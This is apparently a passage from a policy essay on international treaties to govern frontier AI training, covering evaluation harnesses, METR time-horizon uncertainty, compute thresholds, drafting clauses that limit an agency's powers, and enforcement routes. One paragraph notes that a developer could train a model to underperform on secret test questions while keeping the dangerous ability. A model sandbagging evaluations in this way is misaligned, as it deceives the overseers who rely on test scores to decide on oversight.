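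The existing network of institutes does nothing like this at present. Its ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and turned to the science of measurement, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The best-practice document, its first, came out in July 2026 and is guidance for independent evaluators. It leaves out most testing of AI agents, which act over many steps with tools, though AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives agents particular attention in the network's next work. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network.)

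The members have not settled everything a legal trigger would need. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. It lists as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing measured could lead to harm. A voluntary network can leave that question open, but a body that stopped training based on a score would need a risk model to explain why the score matters.

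### What Altman and Amodei asked for

The heads of two frontier AI companies proposed international testing standards to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments.

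The standards Altman proposes are a method of measurement. The verification Amodei proposes would probably also require some outside access, since a state can hardly check a rival's commitments from the rival's own test reports. Neither proposal, as Xinhua reports it, includes an international power to halt training. But Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. A treaty that made this principle binding and let an international body judge the evidence would create a licensing requirement, which his proposal on standards avoids.

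The companies' support is useful, but they have a stake in the outcome. A large developer already employs many testers and can meet an expensive standard more easily than a small competitor can. The American government accepted less than either man proposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Kratsios, again its representative, wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. For now, a common method is therefore the only one of the four rules with a clear prospect of American support.

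### Who chooses the setup

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached this score only with an adapter for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

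The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that an earlier version of Astra had shown an even larger gap in September, scoring 62.7% on that harness and 99.9% on OpenAI's own.

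ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger, and no law depends on it. But suppose a hacking test gave one model the same two scores, and a treaty required training to stop at 80%. Whoever chose the harness would decide whether the developer could continue. A technical committee could make a lawful run unlawful by revising an annex, without any government voting to lower the threshold. A measurement method is the mildest of the four rules on its own, but once a duty to stop depends on it, whoever controls the method also controls production.

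A safety body should normally test a model with the strongest setup it can find, because a criminal or a customer will look for one too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science supports a similar approach. It wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but accepts that they may need different prompts and settings for each model to find out what it can do. The developer usually knows which settings work best, but would have a good reason to withhold them if a high score could end its training run. States could require the developer to share the setup it uses itself and let the testers try to improve on it.

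Someone may write a better harness a year after training ends and so raise a model above the threshold without changing its weights. A body with authority only over training could respond only by forbidding further training of that model.

### Scores near the line

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR is known for estimating a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

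Measurement is difficult partly because models become too capable for the available tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so few remained that could show where its ability ended. If a treaty had set a limit of 24 hours, the estimate would have been half the limit and the top of the interval nearly three times the limit.

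METR has since added much longer tasks, but some important work has no answer that a computer can check. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human judgement is slower and easier to dispute than an automatic score, so a regulator in a hurry would be tempted to test what a computer can score and overlook more important abilities.

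Time horizons also depend on the choice of statistical method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting human testers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, although the rate of progress hardly changed with the method. An increase of that size would raise a model's horizon from 20 hours to about 26 to 29, above the imagined limit of 24. METR's trend is good evidence for a government deciding whether to worry, but a stop order requires a reliable figure for one model, which is much harder to get.

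A treaty can allow for uncertainty in test scores by saying whether the central estimate or the top of the interval counts. Using the top is more cautious, and it gives developers a reason to support better tests, since a narrower interval would help them. A score over the limit could lead to a short pause while people examine the model more closely, and to a longer halt only if they confirm the danger.

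### The four questions

All four rules can serve a purpose within a safety mandate if the tests are designed to detect danger. The mandate would not easily support a compulsory test of general usefulness. For example, the network of institutes recommends testing models in different languages. A safety body could require this to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English answers it in Swahili, but not merely to give Swahili speakers a better product.

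Each of these rules requires more power than the last. A body that may only study and advise can publish a measurement method, but it needs authority to set binding standards before it can impose a duty to test. If the treaty requires it to verify those tests, it plausibly has an implied right to some access, but states should define access to weights expressly because the weights have so much commercial and military value. A duty to stop needs its own article, for the same reasons as the imagined body's stop order.

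Evaluations can be more closely linked to the hazard than compute is, since a hacking test measures something near the danger itself. How close the link is depends on the quality of the test, and a duty to stop again needs a more accurate measure than a duty to report. The first three rules leave the developer free to decide what to produce, but the duty to stop limits that choice. It interferes much less if it responds to a dangerous ability in one model than if it caps general capability.

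### Building to the test

A sceptic may object that even the milder rules will end up governing design, because developers build to the test. Carmakers have done this. In 2012 an American institute funded by car insurers began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and some manufacturers responded by strengthening mainly that side, though nobody had ordered them to. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, only one did equally well.

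The 1922 opinion on farming methods largely answers the legal question, because it treated such effects on production as incidental. The crash test changed the shape of cars without giving the institute authority over the car industry. An AI body could likewise require that a model not help a user make a pathogen, and let the developer choose whether to filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or develop a new method.

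The objection succeeds when the developer has no such choice. A standard that required a particular network design would be a design standard, whatever its title. A test that only one known design could pass would also be a design standard in practice, and the body should then have to show that no less restrictive test would deal with the danger. A test that a model can pass only by being less capable in general is a cap on the product and needs the same express authority as a cap on compute.

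Letting developers know the test questions is also a safety problem, since a developer might train a model to do badly on them while it keeps the ability they were meant to detect. The network of institutes suggests keeping questions or answers private so that models can't learn them in advance. But a company that may lose a training run is entitled to know the rule it must obey. The body could publish the method, the threshold and some sample questions, keep the real questions secret, and let an independent panel examine them if a developer disputes the result.

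## Would a clause disclaiming authority over AI development hold?

A clause disclaiming authority over AI development would probably hold in court if states wrote it into the treaty and named the acts it rules out. But few international bodies answer to a court, and their members can weaken a limit without amending it, by changing a definition or accepting acts that exceed it.

### Promises and limits

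If the director of a new AI agency told the press that it had no wish to govern AI development, the statement would describe the agency's policy, which the next director could change. The ILO made this kind of disclaimer in 1922, and the judges looked to the treaty instead. A public promise can sometimes create a legal duty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. But the UN's International Law Commission confined its 2006 principles on such promises to those made by states. Even a binding promise by the agency would limit how it used its power without removing that power.

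A resolution supported by all the member states would carry more weight, because judges interpreting a treaty consider what the parties later agreed it means. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat several resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as such an agreement, because some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them. A resolution on AI that passed over American or Chinese objections would have the same weakness. The members could also replace it at their next meeting.

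A limit in the treaty binds every part of the agency, whatever its director or assembly would prefer. The members normally have to amend the treaty to remove the limit, and many governments would need their parliaments to approve the amendment.

### Four ways to write a limit

The simplest tool is a narrow purpose clause, such as the one that limits nuclear inspectors to verifying that nobody diverts material to explosives. An AI agency might have the sole purpose of preventing catastrophic harm from frontier training. This would keep it from regulating wages or industrial subsidies. It would limit the agency's methods much less, because banning a paper on algorithms or rationing chips might also help prevent a catastrophe.

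A closed list of powers limits the methods a body can use. The WHO's assembly, for example, can adopt regulations on only five subjects. The WHO's list of functions is looser because the last of its twenty-two items lets it take "all necessary action" to attain its objective. In 1996 the International Court of Justice did not accept that item as a basis for the WHO's question about nuclear weapons, but a careful drafter would still leave it out. Even with a closed list, states could disagree about what each item covers. A power to inspect a training run, for instance, might or might not include a right to copy the model.

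States can also expressly deny an international body a power, as they did in the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, after widespread false claims that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns. Under Article 22(2), nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's Secretariat or Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Nor does the agreement let the Secretariat require countries to take specific actions, such as imposing travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns.

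This denial is clear but narrower than it looks. It covers the Secretariat but not the Conference of the Parties, through which member states can take decisions to promote the agreement's implementation. It also rules out only authority derived from this agreement, so it does not change the WHO's powers under its constitution. The agreement is not yet in force. States cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, for which WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new target of May 2027.

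The fourth tool allows unwritten powers but ties them to the written ones. Article 157(2) of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention does this for the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The Authority has the powers the convention expressly confers, along with incidental powers "implicit in and necessary for the exercise of those powers and functions". This is close to what Judge Hackworth wanted in his 1949 dissent.

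An incidental-powers clause does not make a body's mandate narrow. The Seabed Authority organises an entire industry, and nobody may mine the international seabed under the convention without a plan of work that it has approved. The clause only stops the Authority from inferring new powers from its purpose alone. But the same words would restrain an AI agency with a short list of powers, since a power to inspect could hardly imply a right to ration chips.

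Unlike the other tools, an express denial can settle in advance the cases that drafters foresee. But a lawyer may argue that the drafters allowed whatever they did not deny. The Pandemic Agreement reduces this risk by presenting the measures it rules out, such as lockdowns, as examples. An AI treaty would be safest with a closed list of powers and an express denial of the most likely extensions of those powers.

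### How a limit wears away

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter expressly disclaims any authority for the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. South Africa relied on it in 1946, when India complained to the General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa also wanted the Assembly to ask the International Court whether the matter was domestic. The Assembly declined and adopted a resolution anyway. By 1962 it was urging members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa over apartheid.

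Few people now think the Assembly was wrong about apartheid. But the episode weakens the case for relying on a limiting clause, because the Assembly, accused of exceeding its powers, decided for itself that it had not. The words "intervene" and "essentially" were vague enough to allow this, and a ban on governing "AI development" would be at least as vague.

Courts sometimes accept an organization's practice even when it appears to cross a limit in its charter. Article 12 of the UN Charter forbids the General Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice observed that the two organs had increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel, and held that this accepted practice was consistent with Article 12. A government that wants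 a limit to survive should object in writing the first time the agency crosses it, because several years of silence could look like consent.

Changing a definition can move a limit less visibly. An EU law of July 2026 clarified which parts of a product count as a "safety component" under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the term covers AI whose failure could endanger health or safety, but not AI used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control. That definition helps determine which systems face the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The EU's lawmakers made this change themselves, but in an international agency, the officials who apply a definition may also be able to rewrite it.

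*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, released in September 2025 on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an international agency change which AI research is restricted without amending the treaty. The draft, which is related to the later one by Scher and colleagues, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. A division of the agency's secretariat could modify the definition of restricted research and the boundary between monitored and banned research. An amendment to the treaty needs the acceptance of every member state, but a new definition needs only a majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council. Any fundamental change to an article's purpose requires an amendment. But since the purpose here is to prevent research that advances frontier AI, the council could decide much of what is restricted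 without one.

### Two powers to move a threshold

A compute threshold needs regular revision, so somebody must have the power to change it. The September draft and the AI Act both give officials that power, but under very different conditions.

| | September 2025 draft treaty | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the threshold | The Director-General at once in urgent cases; otherwise the secretariat proposes and the Executive Council decides | The European Commission |
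| Reason required | Inaction would pose a security risk | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art |
| Waiting period | None in urgent cases | Usually three months for objections, which can become six |
| Who can block the change | The Executive Council, after 30 days | The European Parliament or the member governments |
| Effect on a run above the threshold | Prohibited | Duties for the developer, who can contest the classification |
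| Court review | None | The EU's Court of Justice |

Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. If the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes. Ten members make a quorum, so if ten attend and all vote, six can confirm a new worldwide limit on training. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. The draft does not expressly forbid the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed.

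Lowering the training threshold could have grave consequences under this treaty. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without the agency's explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which members may stop with necessary and proportionate force as a last resort. Suppose a laboratory is halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23. The draft counts a run as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but it is unclear whether a laboratory approved this way has explicit authorisation. Members are unlikely to use force against a university over such a run, but the treaty should specify whether approval by silence is enough rather than rely on their judgment.

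The drafters state that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. They also have a serious reason for giving one official so much power, since a sudden advance in algorithms could make the old limit dangerous within days. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention dealt with a similar problem more cautiously. The Seabed Authority's Council could order operations to stop to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, but the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, so one formal objection was enough to end it. A 1994 agreement replaced those voting rules.

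The AI Act is at the other extreme. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says the Commission must amend the threshold when algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that can change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, according to LexisNexis. The Commission must consult national experts, and under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* the change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council of member governments objects in time. Either can also revoke the power, but changes already in force would remain valid, according to SpringLex's *Article 97 Exercise of the delegation*.

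The Court of Justice has enforced the restriction to non-essential elements. In 2012 it annulled rules on border patrols at sea because they involved political choices that only the EU's lawmakers could make. For the same reason, the Commission could not use its power over the threshold to turn a set of duties into a ban on training.

These safeguards slow changes to the threshold. It was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026, a figure that Bertuzzi traces to 2023. The delay matters less in Europe than it would under a treaty that relied on the threshold alone, because the Commission can also classify models that fall below it. A body without that power would need to revise its threshold much faster.

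### A model clause

A clause for an AI training agency could combine the four drafting tools with a restricted power to change the threshold:

1. The Agency's sole purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from covered training runs, which are those above the compute threshold in the Annex.
2. The Agency may only receive notice of covered runs, inspect them, set binding safety standards for them, and order a Party to pause a particular run when an inspection finds a danger listed in the Annex. A pause ends after 30 days unless the Council confirms the danger. The Agency also has the incidental powers necessary to exercise these powers.
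3. Nothing in this Agreement gives any organ of the Agency authority to restrict research or its publication, to allocate computing power, or to favour one use of AI over another. The Agency's practice shall not enlarge its powers.
4. The Council may change the threshold by a two-thirds vote, on evidence that the compute needed to produce a listed danger has changed. If the changes in any one year exceed a factor of three, the excess lapses after six months unless three-quarters of the Parties approve it.
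5. Any Party may ask the Tribunal to set aside an act that exceeds these powers. The act remains in force in the meantime unless the Tribunal suspends it.
6. This Agreement expires after five years unless the Parties renew it.

Paragraph 3 covers every organ because a denial that named only the secretariat would leave the assembly free to claim the same power. The parties could still agree unanimously to something else, since they made the treaty and can change it, but the paragraph's last sentence would make judges more reluctant to infer such an agreement from a few years of silence.

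### When algorithms improve tenfold

Suppose the Annex sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a new algorithm lets developers reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute. A developer could then train a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100 chips about 23 days at half their top speed. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk, and this would be an extreme case.

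The model clause works fairly well. The Council can lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP at once. Unless three-quarters of the parties approve the full change, the threshold rises after six months to about 3.3 × 10^24, the largest lasting reduction the Council can make alone in a year. The smaller developers brought under the agency's authority must report their runs and accept inspections, but they may continue training unless inspectors find a listed danger.

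The annual limit on lowering the threshold does not prevent a large change over many years. If the Council lowered the threshold by a factor of three every year and the parties kept renewing the treaty, then after ten years it would be 10^25 / 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about four days. The agency would then supervise almost everyone who trains a model, without ever having exceeded its annual limit.

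The clause therefore also needs a floor, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, with an amendment required to lower the threshold any further. If the Council cut the threshold by a factor of three each year, it would reach that floor in a little over four years, shortly before the treaty came up for renewal. The parties would then have to decide openly whether they wanted an agency that supervises small developers.

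### When the agency wants to stop a publication

Now suppose a laboratory is about to publish the new algorithm, which is still secret. The agency's staff reasonably fear that publication will enable people they cannot monitor to carry out dangerous training. They ask the laboratory's government to block publication.

The agency could not order the laboratory to keep its method secret, because it has no listed power over publications and paragraph 3 rules out arguing that such a power is necessary for its inspections. It also could not make secrecy a condition of the laboratory's next training run, because that would restrict publication too. The laboratory could publish its method, and the agency could only lower the threshold afterwards.

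But the clause limits the agency, not its members. A government can legislate on any subject and may already have laws for keeping dangerous inventions secret, as the United States does for some patents. If the treaty's confidentiality rules allowed it, the agency could pass on what its inspectors had learned and leave the decision to the government. This would be slower than an order from the agency and would work only where the government was willing. It would also keep a decision about scientific freedom with officials who answer to the scientist's own courts and voters.

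The agency might try to get around the clause through its definitions. Most papers on training methods report experiments, and each experiment that adjusts a model's weights is a small training run. If the threshold were low enough, the agency could demand notice of these experiments and find some danger in them. The floor of 10^23 FLOP would block the most obvious version of this tactic.

### When members want compute shared out

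The last test is harder because the members themselves want the agency to do more. A large majority might, for example, ask it to reserve some of the world's training compute for poorer countries. Paragraph 3 denies it any authority to allocate computing power, so a binding scheme would exceed its legal powers however many states voted for it.

Even so, the agency could start with a modest, voluntary service that matches spare computing capacity with researchers who need it, since it already knows who has chips. Few governments would object. After some years the agency might set priorities for the service, and later look favorably only on those who take part. Popular measures like this are the greatest danger to a limit on the agency's authority, because nobody has much reason to defend the limit against them.

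If states want compute shared, they can openly grant an agency the power to allocate it. The Pandemic Agreement, for example, denies the WHO Secretariat any power over lockdowns but has the WHO develop and coordinate a supply network meant to allocate health products according to risk and need, under the oversight of the Conference of the Parties. An AI treaty could set up something similar, but the agency would then have a double mandate like the IAEA's, unless a separate organisation allocated the compute.

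### Who could enforce the limit

A clause disclaiming authority over AI development would be of little use if nobody could invoke it. The best-known way to do so is through an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, but a state cannot request one. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask about any legal question, and other UN organs and specialised agencies can ask about their own activities if the General Assembly has authorised them to. An AI agency outside the UN system would need a similar authorisation, which the IAEA has, or would have to persuade the General Assembly to request the opinion for it. In either case a majority must vote for the request, and the same majority may have approved the disputed act.

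The route has worked at least once. The organisation now called the International Maritime Organization chose its first Maritime Safety Committee in 1959. Its treaty required at least eight of the fourteen members to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia and Panama ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, but the assembly passed them over, largely because foreigners owned many of the ships under their flags. The assembly then asked the International Court whether it had acted lawfully. In 1960 the Court said by nine votes to five that it had not, and in 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included both countries. It also confirmed the old committee's two years of work.

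That limit was easy to apply because tonnage is a number. An AI treaty could likewise express its limits, where possible, as figures and lists that judges can check.

When a limit is vague, the International Court of Justice presumes that the organisation acted within its powers. In the *Certain Expenses* case of 1962, France and the Soviet Union, among others, had refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, which they considered unlawful in whole or in part. The Court observed that the UN had no procedure for testing the validity of its acts, so each organ must, at least at first, determine its own jurisdiction. It added that if an action was appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires". By nine votes to five, the Court held that the costs were expenses of the UN, which members had to share.

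This presumption would greatly help an AI agency with a broad purpose. Almost any restriction on training could seem appropriate for preventing disasters, and a government that disagreed would have to prove its case. With an express denial of authority, that government could cite the treaty's text. If the treaty denied the agency any authority to ban publications, for example, it would be very hard to presume that such a ban was valid.

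The Law of the Sea Convention offers more protection than the general system. Before the Seabed Authority's Assembly votes on a proposal, a quarter of the members can require an advisory opinion on whether it complies with the convention, and the vote must wait for that opinion. Under Article 187, a single state can also sue the Authority for exceeding its jurisdiction or misusing its power. A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears these cases.

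Under Article 189, the chamber may not replace the Authority's judgement with its own or declare the Authority's rules invalid, but it can decide whether applying a rule in a particular case would exceed the Authority's powers. An AI tribunal with the same restrictions could set aside an order to pause one training run but could not strike down the threshold on which the order was based. Paragraph 5 of the model clause deliberately allows wider review.

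Speed is also a problem. The convention requires the chamber to give advisory opinions urgently, yet its first one, in 2011, took almost nine months. Many training runs would finish in less time. The tribunal therefore needs the power to suspend an order within days, and it should have technical staff who can understand the evidence.

The EU's courts come closest to fully enforcing limits on an international body's authority. A member state or an EU institution can ask them to annul an act for lack of competence without showing that the act harmed it. A company can do so if the act is addressed to it or, under stricter conditions, affects it directly. The applicant has two months to sue. The act normally applies during the case, though the judges can suspend it. If the challenge succeeds, they declare the act void. Germany used this procedure to defeat the EU's first tobacco advertising ban.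 Governments outside Europe have rarely accepted such strong judicial review.

By contrast, the September draft does not provide for judicial review of the agency. Under the dispute procedure in If Anyone Builds It, a state takes its concerns about another state to the Executive Council, which can call for sanctions or require a violator to give up hardware. The same Council approves changes to the thresholds. A state can appeal to the Council if approval of a training run is excessively delayed, but no independent body can rule that the Council has exceeded its authority.

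### Refusing, withholding money and leaving

Without a court, states enforce limits themselves. A government can call an order ultra vires and ignore it, at the risk of being wrong and breaking the treaty. It can also stop paying. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for the disputed operations after the *Certain Expenses* opinion went against them. Under the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two years' contributions. To avoid a confrontation over this rule, the Assembly held almost no formal votes during its 1964 session, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting that the rule apply. The two governments got their way despite the opinion, which a small country could hardly have done.

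Withdrawal is the last resort, and states do not automatically have a right to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal generally allows none, unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how arms control and environmental treaties end. None of these treaties set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its goal, and in most, the exit terms dealt mainly with states that want to leave early.

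Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit training compute. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the organisation could not adopt them alone. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

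The four-month period is based on how fast a rival could catch up. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, members should be free to respond within that time. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

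An expiry date helps check an agency's ambitions, because any extra authority it has gathered must survive a renewal. But developers who expect a limit to end can stockpile chips and prepare for a rush, as Finke points out. They can also lobby governments as the date approaches.

The right to leave protects states from overreach only if leaving is a practical option. Under both the September draft and the later one by Scher and colleagues, a state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. It could still face military action afterwards if it appears to be building superintelligence. These terms make sense if the danger is as great as the drafters believe, since a state could otherwise leave to carry out prohibited training. But they also mean that a member could not realistically leave in protest if the agency began rationing compute for hospitals.

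Withdrawal is a crude way to enforce a limit on the agency, even when it is easy, because a state that leaves to escape overreach also escapes the safety rule. States also withdraw for reasons unrelated to overreach, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build the defences the treaty restricted. A right to take the agency to a tribunal would let a government contest one act and stay bound by the rest.

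### Consent and effectiveness

Supporters of tight limits argue that powerful states will not join without them. The dispute over seabed mining is good evidence for this. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 convention, largely because of its mining rules, including production ceilings and a conference that could eventually impose amendments on states that had not accepted them. The 1994 agreement set these provisions aside, and Germany and Britain then joined. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under an AI agreement is more likely to break it, especially if the other members have no technical means of stopping its training.

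A limiting clause cannot guarantee consent. The United States left the Pandemic Agreement talks in January 2025 even though drafts already denied the WHO any power over lockdowns, and it left the WHO itself a year later. It has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention either. Some governments object to the institution as much as to its powers, so no wording will satisfy them.

The opposing argument is that an agency restricted too tightly will fail at the task that justified creating it. If it cannot regulate research, better algorithms may make its threshold useless. If it needs near-unanimous consent to adapt, it may fall as far behind as the IAEA did with its list of nuclear equipment. Finke expects states to care less about sovereignty as they become more convinced of the danger, and ranks accuracy about the risk above preserving sovereignty. The September draft goes further and argues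 that uncontrolled development would kill everyone, and compared with that, an agency that exceeds its mandate is a small evil.

This argument makes a strong case for letting the agency adjust its numerical threshold, but a weak one for letting it take on new subjects. Algorithms improve every year, so an agency that had to wait for an amendment before changing its threshold would soon be supervising the wrong training runs. It would need authority over a new subject, such as research, much less often, and the consequences for people outside the industry would be greater, so governments can reasonably be asked to decide that themselves. States should therefore let the agency adjust its threshold quickly within fixed bounds, and keep for themselves any decision to add research or the distribution of compute to its mandate.

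The arrangement could still fail if someone published an algorithm that let anyone train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips. The agency would then be unable to do its job under the model clause until the parties amended the treaty, and they might not agree in time. States that consider this likely should give the agency power over research from the start and accept that it would then be governing part of AI development.
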